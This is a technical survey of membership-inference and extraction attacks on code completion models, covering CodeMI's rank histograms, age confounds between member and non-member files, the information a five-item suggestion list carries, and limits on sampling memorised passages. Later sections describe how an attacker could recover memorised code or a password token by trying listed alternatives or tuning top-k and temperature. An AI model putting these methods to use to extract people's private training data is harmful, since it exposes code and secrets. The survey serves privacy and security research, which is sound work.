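Rank tests can work on small completion models trained several times on the same files, but on larger models the published results are close to what guessing would achieve. Most of the direct evidence comes from Wan and colleagues' test for code completion models, CodeMI, which adapts a method first designed for models that sort inputs into categories.

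Like Song and Shmatikov's test, CodeMI classifies a histogram of the true tokens' ranks, but it tests one code file at a time instead of a person's whole collection of texts. Its classifier is a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network. Unlike Song and Shmatikov's linear classifier, it can use combinations of counts, such as many first places together with a few very low ranks.

### Four models and their data

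Wan and colleagues tested CodeMI on four models that complete Python code. One is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and the other three are transformers.

| Target | Training | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | up to 20 passes over 24,000 files | Py150 | Py150 |
| CodeGPT | fine-tuned for 5 passes | Py150 | GitHub, 2023 or later |
| CodeGen, 2 billion parameters | used as released | CodeSearchNet | GitHub, 2023 or later |
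| StarCoder, 15.5 billion parameters | used as released | The Stack | GitHub, 2023 or later |

Py150, CodeSearchNet and The Stack are public collections of code. For the newer files, Wan and colleagues downloaded about 100,000 Python files from GitHub repositories that had at least 20 stars and dated from 1 January 2023 or later. They chose recent code so that it would not overlap with the training data. They left out Copilot because they did not know what it was trained on, so they couldn't have checked CodeMI's results.

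Each target was tested with both LSTM and CodeGPT shadow models, because a real tester may not know the target's design. The LSTM shadow models were trained on 24,000 additional files from Py150, with another 24,000 held back as non-members. For the CodeGPT shadow models, members came from Py150 and non-members came from the newer GitHub files. Increasing the number of shadow models from two to ten made no clear difference.

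### Good results on small models, poor ones on large models

For each target, the next table shows the result from the more accurate kind of shadow model. Half of the test files were members, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The share of non-members flagged is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. The last column shows results for a simpler test that sorts files by perplexity, which requires the model's probabilities.

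| Target | CodeMI accuracy | CodeMI AUC | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Perplexity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.842 | 0.902 | 96% | 28% | 0.776 |
| CodeGPT | 0.730 | 0.804 | 70% | 24% | 0.717 |
| CodeGen | 0.535 | 0.656 | 98% | 91% | 0.661 |
| StarCoder | 0.582 | 0.590 | 75% | 58% | 0.388 |

On the LSTM, CodeMI flagged nearly every member without using any probabilities, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the non-members. If one in ten of an owner's files had been in the training data, about 28% of the flags would be correct.

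On CodeGen, the test flagged almost every file as a member. Wan and colleagues attribute this to large models predicting unfamiliar code well too, so that its true tokens also rank near the top. Nearly every file then looks like a member by the standards CodeMI learned from its small shadow models. The AUC of 0.656 suggests that members still scored somewhat higher on average, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

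On CodeGen, the two simpler tests, perplexity and the average probability of the model's first choice, were more accurate than CodeMI, at 0.612 and 0.584, although Wan and colleagues write that CodeMI outperforms both. The comparison is a little unfair to CodeMI, because the simpler tests labelled exactly half of the files as members, which happened to be the right proportion. The AUCs of CodeMI and perplexity were almost equal, so using ranks instead of probabilities hardly reduced performance on this model.

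StarCoder's perplexity AUC of 0.388 means that the model usually predicted the non-members better than the members. Training on a file should make it easier to predict, so the two groups of files probably differed in some other way.

CodeMI did best when the target model had overfitted, meaning it predicted its training files much better than similar new ones. The LSTM's first choice was right for 70.7% of tokens in its training files and 54.0% in test files, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. For CodeGPT, the figures were 76.7% and 74.0%, a gap of 2.7 points. Wan and colleagues expect an even smaller gap for CodeGen and StarCoder, which they say were trained on very large collections in a single pass.

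One of their examples shows how overfitting affects a token's rank. The LSTM ranked `StringIO` first in a file from its training data. In a file it had not seen, it ranked the same token 114th at one position and sixth at another. A five-item list would include `StringIO` in the first file and omit it at both positions in the second, but it would not show whether the token had ranked sixth or 114th.

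### Shorter lists and fewer queries

Wan and colleagues use a five-item menu as their example, but their paper reports no separate result for lists of that length. The accuracies in the table appear to come from full rankings. In another experiment, they varied the number of visible tokens from one to the whole vocabulary. The paper presents those results in a graph, and the text gives no figures for the shortest lists.

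They report that longer lists clearly improved the test on the LSTM and CodeGPT. They call the AUC acceptable at 100 or 1,000 tokens for every target except StarCoder, and say that beyond a certain length the test could succeed without the rest of the ranking. They attribute this to how often the true token ranks near the top. In code, it often ranks first, so a list of 1,000 already includes most of the true tokens. This is encouraging for a tester with a long list, but even 100 tokens is 20 times as many as the menu shows.

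The tester may also have a limited number of queries, each of which asks the model for the next token at one position. With 160 randomly chosen queries, CodeMI's accuracy was 0.820 on the LSTM and 0.654 on CodeGPT, but with fewer than 40 it performed poorly. Choosing the positions with the rarest true tokens worked much better, and 20 such queries gave an accuracy of 0.814 on the LSTM and 0.607 on CodeGPT. Those 20 queries kept about nine-tenths of the full test's advantage over guessing on the LSTM, but less than half on CodeGPT.

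Wan and colleagues varied list length and the number of queries separately, so they have no result for someone who sees five suggestions per list and makes 20 queries. That result can't be estimated from their two experiments, because the rare tokens that make 20 queries sufficient often don't appear on a five-item list.

### An independent test on eight code models

*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested CodeMI on eight code models from the StarCoder, CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder families, ranging from 1.1 billion to 33 billion parameters. On Python functions, CodeMI's average AUC was 0.511, and its highest on any model was 0.533. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified none of the members. Perplexity had an average AUC of 0.612 and identified 10.6% of members at the same false positive rate.

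This task was harder than Wan and colleagues' in one respect, because a function usually has fewer tokens than a file. CodeMI also used two CodeGPT shadow models to imitate targets many times their size, the weakness that *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* warns about. Still, the result agrees with the poor accuracy that the original paper reported on CodeGen and StarCoder.

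In Li and colleagues' results, CodeMI and perplexity both had their highest AUCs on the two CodeLlama models. This is odd because the supposed members came from the documented training data of the other two model families, and public documentation does not establish that CodeLlama trained on them. CodeLlama may have trained on the same public code, or the tests may have been detecting something other than membership, most likely the age of the code.

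### Membership or age?

The non-members in Li and colleagues' study date from 2024 or later, and most of those in Wan and colleagues' study date from 2023 or later. Newer code uses libraries, functions and names that did not exist when the model was trained. A model will tend to rank those tokens lower, even if it never trained on the older files in the comparison. A test could therefore separate members from non-members by age and appear to detect membership. This could happen with CodeMI even though it uses only the ranks and not the code itself.

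In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how serious this problem can be with "blind" tests, which try to tell members from non-members without querying any model. If the two groups differ only in membership, a blind test can do no better than guessing. But on eight published datasets of text or captioned images, blind tests beat the best reported membership tests.

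One of those datasets, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 or later as non-members. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best membership test identified 43.2% of members. A blind test that only checked the dates mentioned on each page identified 52.3%, and one that counted words identified 94.7%. Even a one-month gap produced detectable differences. Scientific papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to mention the model as papers from February.

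The same problem affects code. Jónsson (2026), in *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples*, trained a blind word-counting classifier on Java files whose membership in the training data of StarCoder2-3B and Mellum-4B was known. Its AUC was 0.915, while the best membership test, which used the models' probabilities, reached only 0.70. Members and non-members probably differed in more than age. All the files had restrictive licences, and a licence filter should have removed the members from the training data, so the members may have been unusual in other ways.

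Jónsson then kept only files that the blind classifier could not easily assign to either group. A newly trained blind classifier still had an AUC of about 0.66, and the membership tests scored between 0.58 and 0.63. Jónsson concludes that these tests are effectively random on code once the two groups are comparable, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The blind classifier learned from labelled examples, which gave it an advantage over tests that only measured how well the model predicted each file. Because the membership tests scored lower than the classifier, their scores could come from differences between the files, but this does not establish that the models reveal nothing about their training data.

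In a 2026 revision of their study, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of age more directly. They kept the same 600 member functions and the same models but used progressively newer non-members:

| Non-members | Perplexity AUC |
|---|---|
| original set, 2024 onwards | 0.578 |
| late 2025 | 0.629 |
| January to July 2026 | 0.738 |

The AUC rose by 0.16 even though the models and the members stayed the same, so a tester who used only the newest functions would have thought the perplexity test much better than it was. Li and colleagues did not include CodeMI in this experiment.

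*Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) introduces SynPrune, a test that ignores tokens dictated by Python's syntax, such as the `in` required in a `for` loop. SynPrune improved the average AUC by 15.4% over earlier tests, but the non-member code used to evaluate it dates from after the models' training cut-offs. The improvement may have come from making membership easier to detect, or from giving more weight to newer names and libraries.

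### What the objection does to CodeMI's results

The objection does not apply to the LSTM result, because both members and non-members came from Py150. CodeMI was nearly as accurate on the LSTM when it used CodeGPT shadow models (0.838). The members for those shadow models were older than the non-members, so the classifier could have learned to recognise a file's age. Its success on a target without that age difference suggests that it also learned how a model behaves on its training files.

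CodeGPT's accuracy of 0.730 is less reliable. Non-members were newer than members for both the target and the shadow models. Accuracy fell to 0.688 with LSTM shadow models, which had no age difference to learn from. The drop could be due to the missing age clue or to the difference in design between an LSTM and CodeGPT. Even 0.688 might be too high, since CodeGPT may have ranked tokens in the newer files lower because they were unfamiliar.

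A tester could check this by running CodeMI on CodeGPT before its fine-tuning on Py150. If the test still separated the two groups, most of the evidence would come from the files. Wan and colleagues' two simpler tests can't settle the question, because both depend on the target's output.

A difference in age between members and non-members does not always make a test look better, though. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared carefully matched members and non-members with unmatched ones. On web pages about mathematics, removing the matching raised the AUC of the perplexity test by 0.29, but it lowered the AUC by 0.31 for a related test that adjusts for how easily a text can be compressed. Such a difference may also have lowered StarCoder's perplexity AUC, which was 0.388. Because the effect varies, there is no standard amount to subtract from CodeMI's scores.

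Some tests are less sensitive to age because they compare two predictions that age affects similarly. One such test in Li and colleagues' study compares each function with slightly altered copies of itself. Its AUC hardly changed as the non-members became newer, but it started at only about 0.57. Koohestani (2026) also used altered copies in *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference* and consistently improved on plain loss for code models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. This test worked best on small and medium-sized files and got worse on very large ones.

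### Tests that use every probability

The full set of probabilities determines the ranking, so the best possible test using probabilities is at least as good as the best rank test. Recent studies with comparable groups of members and non-members therefore give some idea of what a rank test might achieve on a large model.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the age problem by using a copy of a model saved partway through training. It treated text the model had already seen as members and text it would see later as non-members. The two groups were comparable because the training data had been shuffled. Blind tests did no better than guessing, as they should. None of the six membership tests did significantly better than guessing either, on Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The highest AUC was 0.513.

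Pythia's training data is mostly text, and Wang and colleagues note that the tests might still work on its GitHub files, where an earlier study had more success. But that study's benchmark excluded non-members that closely resembled the training data, which can make the remaining non-members differ from members. Jónsson reports that other researchers left out the benchmark's GitHub files for this reason.

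Shi and colleagues report separate results for code. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. They chose members and non-members that fell just on either side of the developers' quality threshold and had similar vocabularies. A blind classifier could not tell them apart. The membership tests had an average AUC of 0.56 for Python and 0.59 for Java. Counting only tests that did reasonably well overall, the averages were 0.59 and 0.64. The code sample was small, with 156 members and 156 non-members.

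The best test had an average AUC of 0.68 across every kind of text. Much of that came from sets of mathematics problems written or collected for training. On one of these sets, the better tests averaged 0.88, so large models can reveal membership quite clearly for some data, though apparently not for ordinary code.

The most successful test in Li and colleagues' study was ReCaLL, which measures how a model's predictions change when some non-members are added to its prompt. It averaged an AUC of 0.796 on Python. Li and colleagues suspect that the age of the code helped, since the added functions were as recent as the non-members being tested. On Shi and colleagues' matched data, ReCaLL averaged 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

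These tests all take little compute, so they may have failed because they are too weak. Hayes and colleagues used a much stronger test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which compares the target model's loss on a sample with the losses of many reference models, some trained with that sample and some without it. They drew members and non-members at random from the same web text and used 128 reference models for each attack. On models trained for one pass, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Of the 1,000 samples that LiRA scored highest in one experiment, 713 were members, which is far better than guessing, and 287 were false positives.

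Even LiRA's strength may depend on overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which covers machine learning models more generally, found that LiRA's advantage shrank considerably when developers used standard methods to prevent overfitting. The samples LiRA flagged with the most confidence also changed from run to run, although its overall ranking of samples remained informative.

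Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that tests can still succeed on large models if they combine evidence from many documents. CodeMI instead judges each file separately, which is much harder with such a weak signal.

Training repeatedly on the same data makes that data easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for one pass over a full dataset and another of the same design for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 on the first model and 0.744 on the second. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

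CodeMI's results follow a similar pattern. It did best on the LSTM, which was trained for up to 20 passes over its data, next best on CodeGPT, trained for five, and worst on the two large models, which Wan and colleagues describe as trained for one. The four models also differed in size and data, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation. But a completion model that a company has fine-tuned for several passes on its own code may have more in common with CodeGPT than with StarCoder, and would be a more promising target for a rank test.

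## How much information remains in five ranked tokens?

Even if a model was fine-tuned for several passes, membership may be hard to test from a list of five tokens, because the list omits the lower ranks that CodeMI uses. At each position, the tester sees only whether the true token is in the top five and, if so, its rank. This is weak evidence of membership, but it can add up over a long piece of code. If the service also returns probabilities, they provide much more information than the ranks alone.

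### What the cut removes

The ranks in Wan and colleagues' toy example belong to five tokens of a sorting function:

| True token | Rank in full | On a five-item list |
|---|---|---|
| `arr[j]` | 2 | 2 |
| `>` | 3 | 3 |
| `arr[j+1]` | 6 | absent |
| `swapped` | 10 | absent |
| `=` | 7 | absent |

The three absent tokens still provide some information, because each must have ranked sixth or lower. Statisticians call such ranks censored, meaning that they lie beyond a known limit by an unknown amount. Lifespans are censored in the same way when a study ends while some participants are still alive.

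A tester who drops censored ranks will get misleading results. The two visible ranks average 2.5, while all five average 5.6. Tokens ranked 2, 3, 70, 900 and 4,000 would also appear to average 2.5. Song and Shmatikov avoid this mistake by also counting the missing words. Each position then has six possible outcomes: first, second, third, fourth, fifth or absent.

Cutting a completion list to five items hides differences among ranks below fifth. `StringIO` ranked first in Wan and colleagues' training code, but 114th and sixth in unseen code. A five-item list would still show the contrast between training and unseen code, but not the difference between the two lower ranks. If training had moved a token from 114th to sixth, the tester would have seen no change, whereas a move from sixth to fifth would have been visible.

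A longer list can also make a simple yes-or-no test worse. With six items, `StringIO` would appear both in the training code and at one of the unseen positions, so the tester would need to check its rank as well as its presence. This example probably shows a sharper contrast than usual, since Wan and colleagues chose it to illustrate their test on the model that had overfitted most.

### How much a list could carry

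One way to measure the effect of the cut is to count the different outputs a tester could receive. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) does this for programs that handle secrets. A program with N distinguishable outputs has a capacity of $\log_2 N$ bits, the most that one output could reveal.

CodeGPT has a vocabulary of 50,234 tokens. For an ordered list of five, the capacity is

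$$\log_2(50{,}234 \times 50{,}233 \times 50{,}232 \times 50{,}231 \times 50{,}230) \approx 78 \text{ bits},$$

and for a full ranking it is $\log_2(50{,}234!)$, or about 712,000 bits. A rank test uses much less than this, because it looks only for the true token:

| What the tester records | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| Full ranking | about 712,000 |
| Five tokens in order | 78.1 |
| Five tokens in no order | 71.2 |
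| The top token | 15.6 |
| The exact rank of the true token | 15.6 |
| The true token's place in the top five, or its absence | 2.6 |

No real model can produce all the orderings behind the figure of 712,000. A language model summarises the preceding code as a list of numbers, then multiplies those numbers by a fixed matrix to get the logits. The summary is much shorter than the vocabulary, which makes most orderings impossible. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a random matrix for seven tokens and a summary of three numbers. The matrix can produce 352 of the 5,040 conceivable orderings.

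For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and a summary of $d$ numbers, the number of possible orderings grows no faster than $v^{2d}$. One model in the study has 50,304 tokens and a summary of 512 numbers, so an ordering can carry at most roughly 16,000 bits, about 200 times the capacity of a five-item list. If every ordering were possible, the figure would be 712,000 bits, or about 9,000 times that capacity.

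The same limit barely affects short lists. Basri and Jacobs (2026) found in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. So 78 bits is still a reasonable ceiling for five tokens, although the code before the cursor makes most possible lists extremely unlikely.

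### Why capacity is not leakage

Capacity is the most an output could reveal, while leakage is what it reveals about a particular secret, given how likely each output is. A password check has two outputs, right and wrong, so its capacity is 1 bit. But if the password is a random 64-bit string, Heusser and Malacaria calculate that one guess leaks only about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "wrong".

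Most of the information in a completion list reflects the code before the cursor, which the tester supplied, and the model's general knowledge of the programming language, rather than membership in the training data. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most 1 bit. The list can hold 78 bits, which is more than enough for that answer, but it may still not contain it.

Suppose that rare true tokens appear on the list 60% of the time in members and 45% of the time in non-members, and that half the files under test are members. These rates are invented. The average information about membership from checking one list is

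$$H(0.525) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.60) + H(0.45)\right] \approx 0.016 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. For common tokens that appear 97% of the time in members and 96% in non-members, the result is about 0.0005 bits, roughly a thirtieth as much.

A full ranking can also reveal something about a model's training without showing whether a particular document was included. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a small model, then trained the model for one more step on a random document. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. Someone with the updated weights could therefore tell that the rankings came from a different version, but not which document had caused the change. Short lists are rarely enough to tell versions apart. When the same researchers compared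 the open model OLMo 3 8B with a version that had received further training, they needed the first 2,481 tokens of a ranking to rule out the further-trained version.

The best possible membership test on the full ranking is at least as good as the best possible test on five items, because anyone with the full ranking can cut it down to five. A particular classifier may still do worse when given more of the ranking. In one of Song and Shmatikov's experiments on Reddit, with shadow models trained on Wikipedia, the AUC was 0.589 with one word shown and 0.525 with five. The longer list included everything in the shorter one, so either the classifier made poorer use of it or the difference was due to chance.

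### Adding up evidence from many positions

A tester can get more evidence by checking more positions. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) compared a model's loss on each token with that of a reference model and found that evidence of a text's membership in the training data accumulated over many tokens, some of which contributed more than others.

The simplest way to combine five-item lists is to count how many of them contain the true token. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the true token appears for a member, and $p_0$ the chance for a non-member. Over $n$ independent positions, the expected counts differ by $n(p_1 - p_0)$, and the variance of the difference is $n[p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)]$. The AUC is the chance that the member has the higher count, with ties counted as half. Treating the difference as normally distributed gives

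$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(p_1-p_0)}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For 20 rare tokens at the invented rates of 60% and 45%, this is $\Phi(0.96)$, or about 0.83.

| Independent positions | AUC, rare tokens (60% and 45%) | AUC, common tokens (97% and 96%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
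| 20 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

It would take about 620 of these common tokens to match 20 rare ones. *JUMP* (2026), which tests models that predict a missing token from the text on both sides, explains that such tokens contribute little because the model gives a token a high probability when the context makes it almost certain, whether or not it trained on that text. Including many of these tokens dilutes the useful evidence, so *JUMP* discards any position where the true token has a probability above 0.99. A tester with only a ranked list can't apply that rule, but can save queries by skipping tokens that the syntax dictates, as *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* does.

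Wan and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a rough comparison with real models, because accuracy is the rate at which the true token appears on a list of one. With training accuracy as $p_1$ and test accuracy as $p_0$, the formula gives an AUC of 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.58 for CodeGPT over 20 independent positions. The results for the overfitted LSTM and the better-generalised CodeGPT are similar to those from the invented rates for rare and common tokens, respectively.

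A count also ignores the order of the list. Suppose the 60% for members is 30% in first place and 30% in second to fifth, while the 45% for non-members is 15% in first place and 30% in second to fifth. A test that weights each outcome by how much more often it occurs in members would have an AUC of about 0.89 over 20 positions, compared with 0.83 for the simple count. A tester would need good shadow models to learn those weights.

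An AUC of 0.83 still leaves verdicts on individual files unreliable. If the tester calls a file a member when at least 11 of the 20 rare tokens appear, the test catches 76% of members and wrongly flags 25% of non-members. Requiring 15 tokens lowers the false positive rate to 0.6%, but the test then catches only 13% of members. With 40 positions and a threshold of 26, it would catch 32% of members at a false positive rate of 0.9%.

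### Why real code gives less evidence

These calculations assume that each position provides independent evidence, but tokens in the same file are related. For example, once a new variable name has appeared, the model may easily predict every later use of it, so those uses would reveal little beyond what the first did.

Even weak dependence between positions can lower the AUC noticeably. If every pair of positions has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the count grows by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the AUC for 20 rare tokens falls from 0.83 to 0.71. Doubling the number of positions raises it only to 0.73, and adding more can't raise it above about 0.75. In real code, distant tokens are probably less correlated, so the evidence could keep growing, but more slowly than the table suggests.

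A tester can use some of this dependence. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) adapted the LiRA test to account for correlations between the losses on different tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted test caught up to 87.5 times as many members as the ordinary version. However, it needed the loss on every token, and with fewer than 16 shadow models a simpler version did slightly better. A tester could try the same approach with positions on a five-item list, but the lists would reveal much less about how the tokens vary together.

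Code length also limits the evidence. Wan and colleagues report that the most common fifth of the vocabulary made up 96.6% of all tokens in CodeGPT's training data. If the other 3.4% are the rare tokens, a file needs about 585 tokens to contain 20 of them and about 1,170 to contain 40. Many functions are shorter than that. The normal approximation is also crude for very short snippets, where the count can take only a few values.

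Other tests perform poorly on small samples even when they have every probability. When Jawad and colleagues used only two or five tokens per text, their test caught very few members at a 1% false positive rate. In a set of news articles, the non-members that Ilić and colleagues' test wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members.

Some extra tokens in a long file help more than others. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) found a clear difference in average loss between members and non-members over the first 100 tokens of a text, but a smaller one over the last 100. By the end of a text, the model has a lot of context, which can make even unfamiliar text easier to predict.

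### What probabilities add to the order

Suppose the true token ranks first in both a member and a non-member, but with a probability of 0.99 in the member and 0.70 in the non-member. The ordered lists look the same. A tester who has the probabilities can calculate a loss of 0.01 for the member and 0.36 for the non-member. If this happened at 20 positions, the true token would rank first 20 times in each file, but the product of the probabilities would be about 0.82 for the member and 0.0008 for the non-member.

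A token may have a probability of 0.99 simply because it is easy to predict, so testing whether the model trained on a file requires a comparison, such as the same token's probability in a base model that did not train on the file. With such a comparison, even easy tokens can be useful. In one experiment, Rossi and colleagues got better results by keeping only the two tokens with the lowest loss in each text. Tokens like these usually rank first, so their ranks would have revealed nothing.

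The five probabilities also show how much probability lies outside the list. In the `load_settings` example, the remainder is 0.12, which is a looser limit on `toml` than the 0.04 set by the fifth item. Sometimes the remainder gives the tighter limit. If the five probabilities were 0.70, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, only 0.01 would remain, so an absent token could have a probability of at most 0.01. A service that rescales the five probabilities hides this remainder.

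An upper limit on a token's probability gives only a lower limit on its loss. For `toml`, the probability limit of 0.04 means a loss of at least 3.2, while the actual loss is 4.2. If the true token had a probability of 0.00001, its loss would be 11.5, but the list could still give a minimum of 3.2. A tester who used the minimum as an estimate would therefore underestimate the loss most for the least likely tokens, which could make non-members look more like members.

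### Which likelihood tests still work

Many membership tests start from the average log-likelihood, as *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) explains. For a text of $n$ tokens, this is

$$\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \cdots + \log q_n}{n},$$

where $q_1$ is the model's probability for the first true token, $q_2$ its probability for the second, given the first, and so on. The sum includes every position, so a single absent token is enough to prevent an exact calculation. The same is true of perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the negative of this average. The tester can still calculate an upper limit for the average log-likelihood and a lower limit for the perplexity.

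*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) describes two tests that truncation affects even more. Min-K% averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, which are most often missing from a short list. Min-K%++ also compares each true token's log probability with the mean and spread of log probabilities across the vocabulary. Five probabilities are not enough to calculate that mean and spread exactly, even if the true token ranks first.

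| Test | Probabilities it needs | Effect of a five-item list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss or perplexity | every true token | gives only a limit if any true token is absent |
| Min-K% | the least likely true tokens | often lacks the tokens it needs |
| Min-K%++ | the whole vocabulary at each position | incomplete at every position |
| Ilić and colleagues' test | true tokens that don't rank first, in two models | exact only where both lists show the token |
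| Jawad and colleagues' test | the least likely true tokens, in two models | can sometimes use limits instead |
| Average first-choice probability | the top token | complete |

Ilić and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model at positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong. They divide the sum of the increases in the true tokens' log probabilities by the sum of the decreases. With every log probability available, this test had an AUC of 0.893 on their fine-tuned Python model. With only a five-item list from that model, the test could use only positions where the true token ranked second to fifth and also appeared in the base model's list.

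Jawad and colleagues' test needs only the direction of each change, so an upper bound on a missing token's probability can be enough. Suppose the base model's list omits `toml` and ends with a token at 0.04, while the fine-tuned model's list shows `toml` at 0.05. The base model gave `toml` at most 0.04, so its probability must have risen. If both lists omit `toml`, the direction remains unknown. Truncation also makes it harder to choose which tokens to compare, because a token missing from the list at one position can be more likely than a token shown at another. Where the first choice has a probability of 0.99, the second may have only 0.003, while a token missing from the list at another position may have 0.015.

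One of the simpler tests in Wan and colleagues' study averages the probability of the model's first choice. Truncating the list doesn't affect this test, because it uses only the top item's probability and doesn't look up the true token. On CodeGen, it had an AUC of 0.625, close to the 0.661 for perplexity, although the age of the files may have contributed to both scores.

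## Does a short list stop memorised code from being reproduced?

A short list does little to stop a model from reproducing code it has memorised well, because reproducing that code takes only the top item at each step. Cutting the list to five items weakens membership tests by hiding the ranks of unlikely tokens, but it doesn't hide a thoroughly memorised passage, because all of that passage's tokens are likely.

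In the `load_settings` example, the file continues with `toml.load(f)`. A model that ranks `toml` seventh will suggest `json` instead, which doesn't match the file. But if training had raised `toml` to first place, and each later token also ranked first given the ones before it, a tool that showed only one suggestion would reproduce the whole line.

A service can reproduce memorised code even if the tokens don't have very high probabilities. If every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 90%, ordinary sampling rarely produces the whole suffix. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would produce it every time.

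Researchers often measure extraction with greedy decoding, commonly using a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Liu and colleagues describe a shortcut for people who have the model and the passage, which is to run the model over the text once and check whether every true token ranks first.

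A list of five suggestions can even help an attacker when the model has memorised a passage imperfectly. Suppose each suggestion is a single token, and nine tokens of a ten-token passage rank first while the other ranks between second and fifth. Greedy decoding gets that token wrong, but an attacker can choose another from the list and let the model continue. With ten positions and four alternatives at each, there are only 40 sequences to try. If two tokens rank between second and fifth, there are 720. The attacker still needs a way to recognise the correct sequence.

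### How ranks limit the chance of success

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on the chance of making a model write a particular passage. They suppose that the attacker can choose the top-k setting and the temperature separately for each token, and that the prompt contains the real text before the passage. If the true token at position $t$ has rank $r_t$, one attempt at a passage of $l$ tokens succeeds with probability at most

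$$p^* = \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}.$$

For `toml`, in seventh place, a top-k setting below 7 would rule the token out. With top-k at exactly 7, it competes with six likelier tokens, and the temperature determines how the seven share the probability:

| Temperature | Chance of picking `toml` |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 12.2% |
| very high | approaches 14.3%, or 1/7 |

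The chance of sampling `toml` can't exceed 1/7, because six other tokens are at least as likely at every temperature. Multiplying the limits for all the positions gives the formula.

The paper's main text makes this argument correctly, using a high temperature. The proof in the appendix instead lets the temperature fall towards zero, which would give almost all the probability to `json` and almost none to `toml`. The limit is still correct, but reaching it requires a high temperature.

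A real attacker would rarely reach this limit, because they would have to know each token's rank in advance and change the settings from one token to the next. For a ten-token passage in which the first nine tokens rank first and the last ranks 40th, the limit is 1/40. An attacker who kept top-k at 40 and the temperature very high throughout would have a chance of about 1/40 at every token, or roughly one in $10^{16}$ for the whole passage.

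The limit may be too low in other ways. It covers top-k and temperature but not settings such as `logit_bias`, which can change the ranking. A different prompt might also give the true tokens better ranks. Liu and colleagues looked for such prompts on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails. The optimised prompts took hundreds of times more queries to construct but barely outperformed the 50 real tokens that came before the passage. That is reassuring for this model, though a better prompt may still exist.

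### Counting the attempts

Liu and colleagues measure the difficulty of extraction as $b = -\log_2 p^*$, so an attacker needs $2^b$ attempts on average. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where engineers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. For a whole collection of protected text, $b$ is the difficulty of extracting the easiest passage of the chosen length.

Their estimate of $b$ also depends on $m$, the number of tokens whose probabilities the service reveals at each position. The estimate uses 1/rank if the true token is among those $m$. Otherwise, it uses the token's ordinary probability, on the assumption that the attacker can't tune the settings for a token they can't see.

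The table applies this rule to three passages of ten tokens. Any token that doesn't rank first ranks 40th and has a probability of 0.002.

| Passage | $m$ of 40 or more | $m$ of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens rank first | $b = 0$, one attempt | $b = 0$, one attempt |
| One token ranks 40th | $b \approx 5.3$, 40 attempts | $b \approx 9.0$, 500 attempts |
| Three tokens rank 40th | $b \approx 16.0$, 64,000 attempts | $b \approx 26.9$, 125 million attempts |

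Reducing $m$ to five makes no difference to the first passage, but it multiplies the expected number of attempts by 12.5 for the second and by almost 2,000 for the third. The limit is therefore most useful for passages that the model has memorised poorly. If a passage takes 500 attempts on average, someone who could automate the requests could still make that many, with about a 63% chance of at least one success.

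The rule for hidden tokens is only an estimate. Suppose the attacker knows where the difficult token comes, perhaps because it begins a password. They could set top-k to 100 and the temperature very high at that position, without seeing any probabilities. The true token would then have about a 1% chance of being sampled, five times its ordinary probability. A service that hides probabilities but lets callers control sampling could therefore leak more than the estimate suggests.

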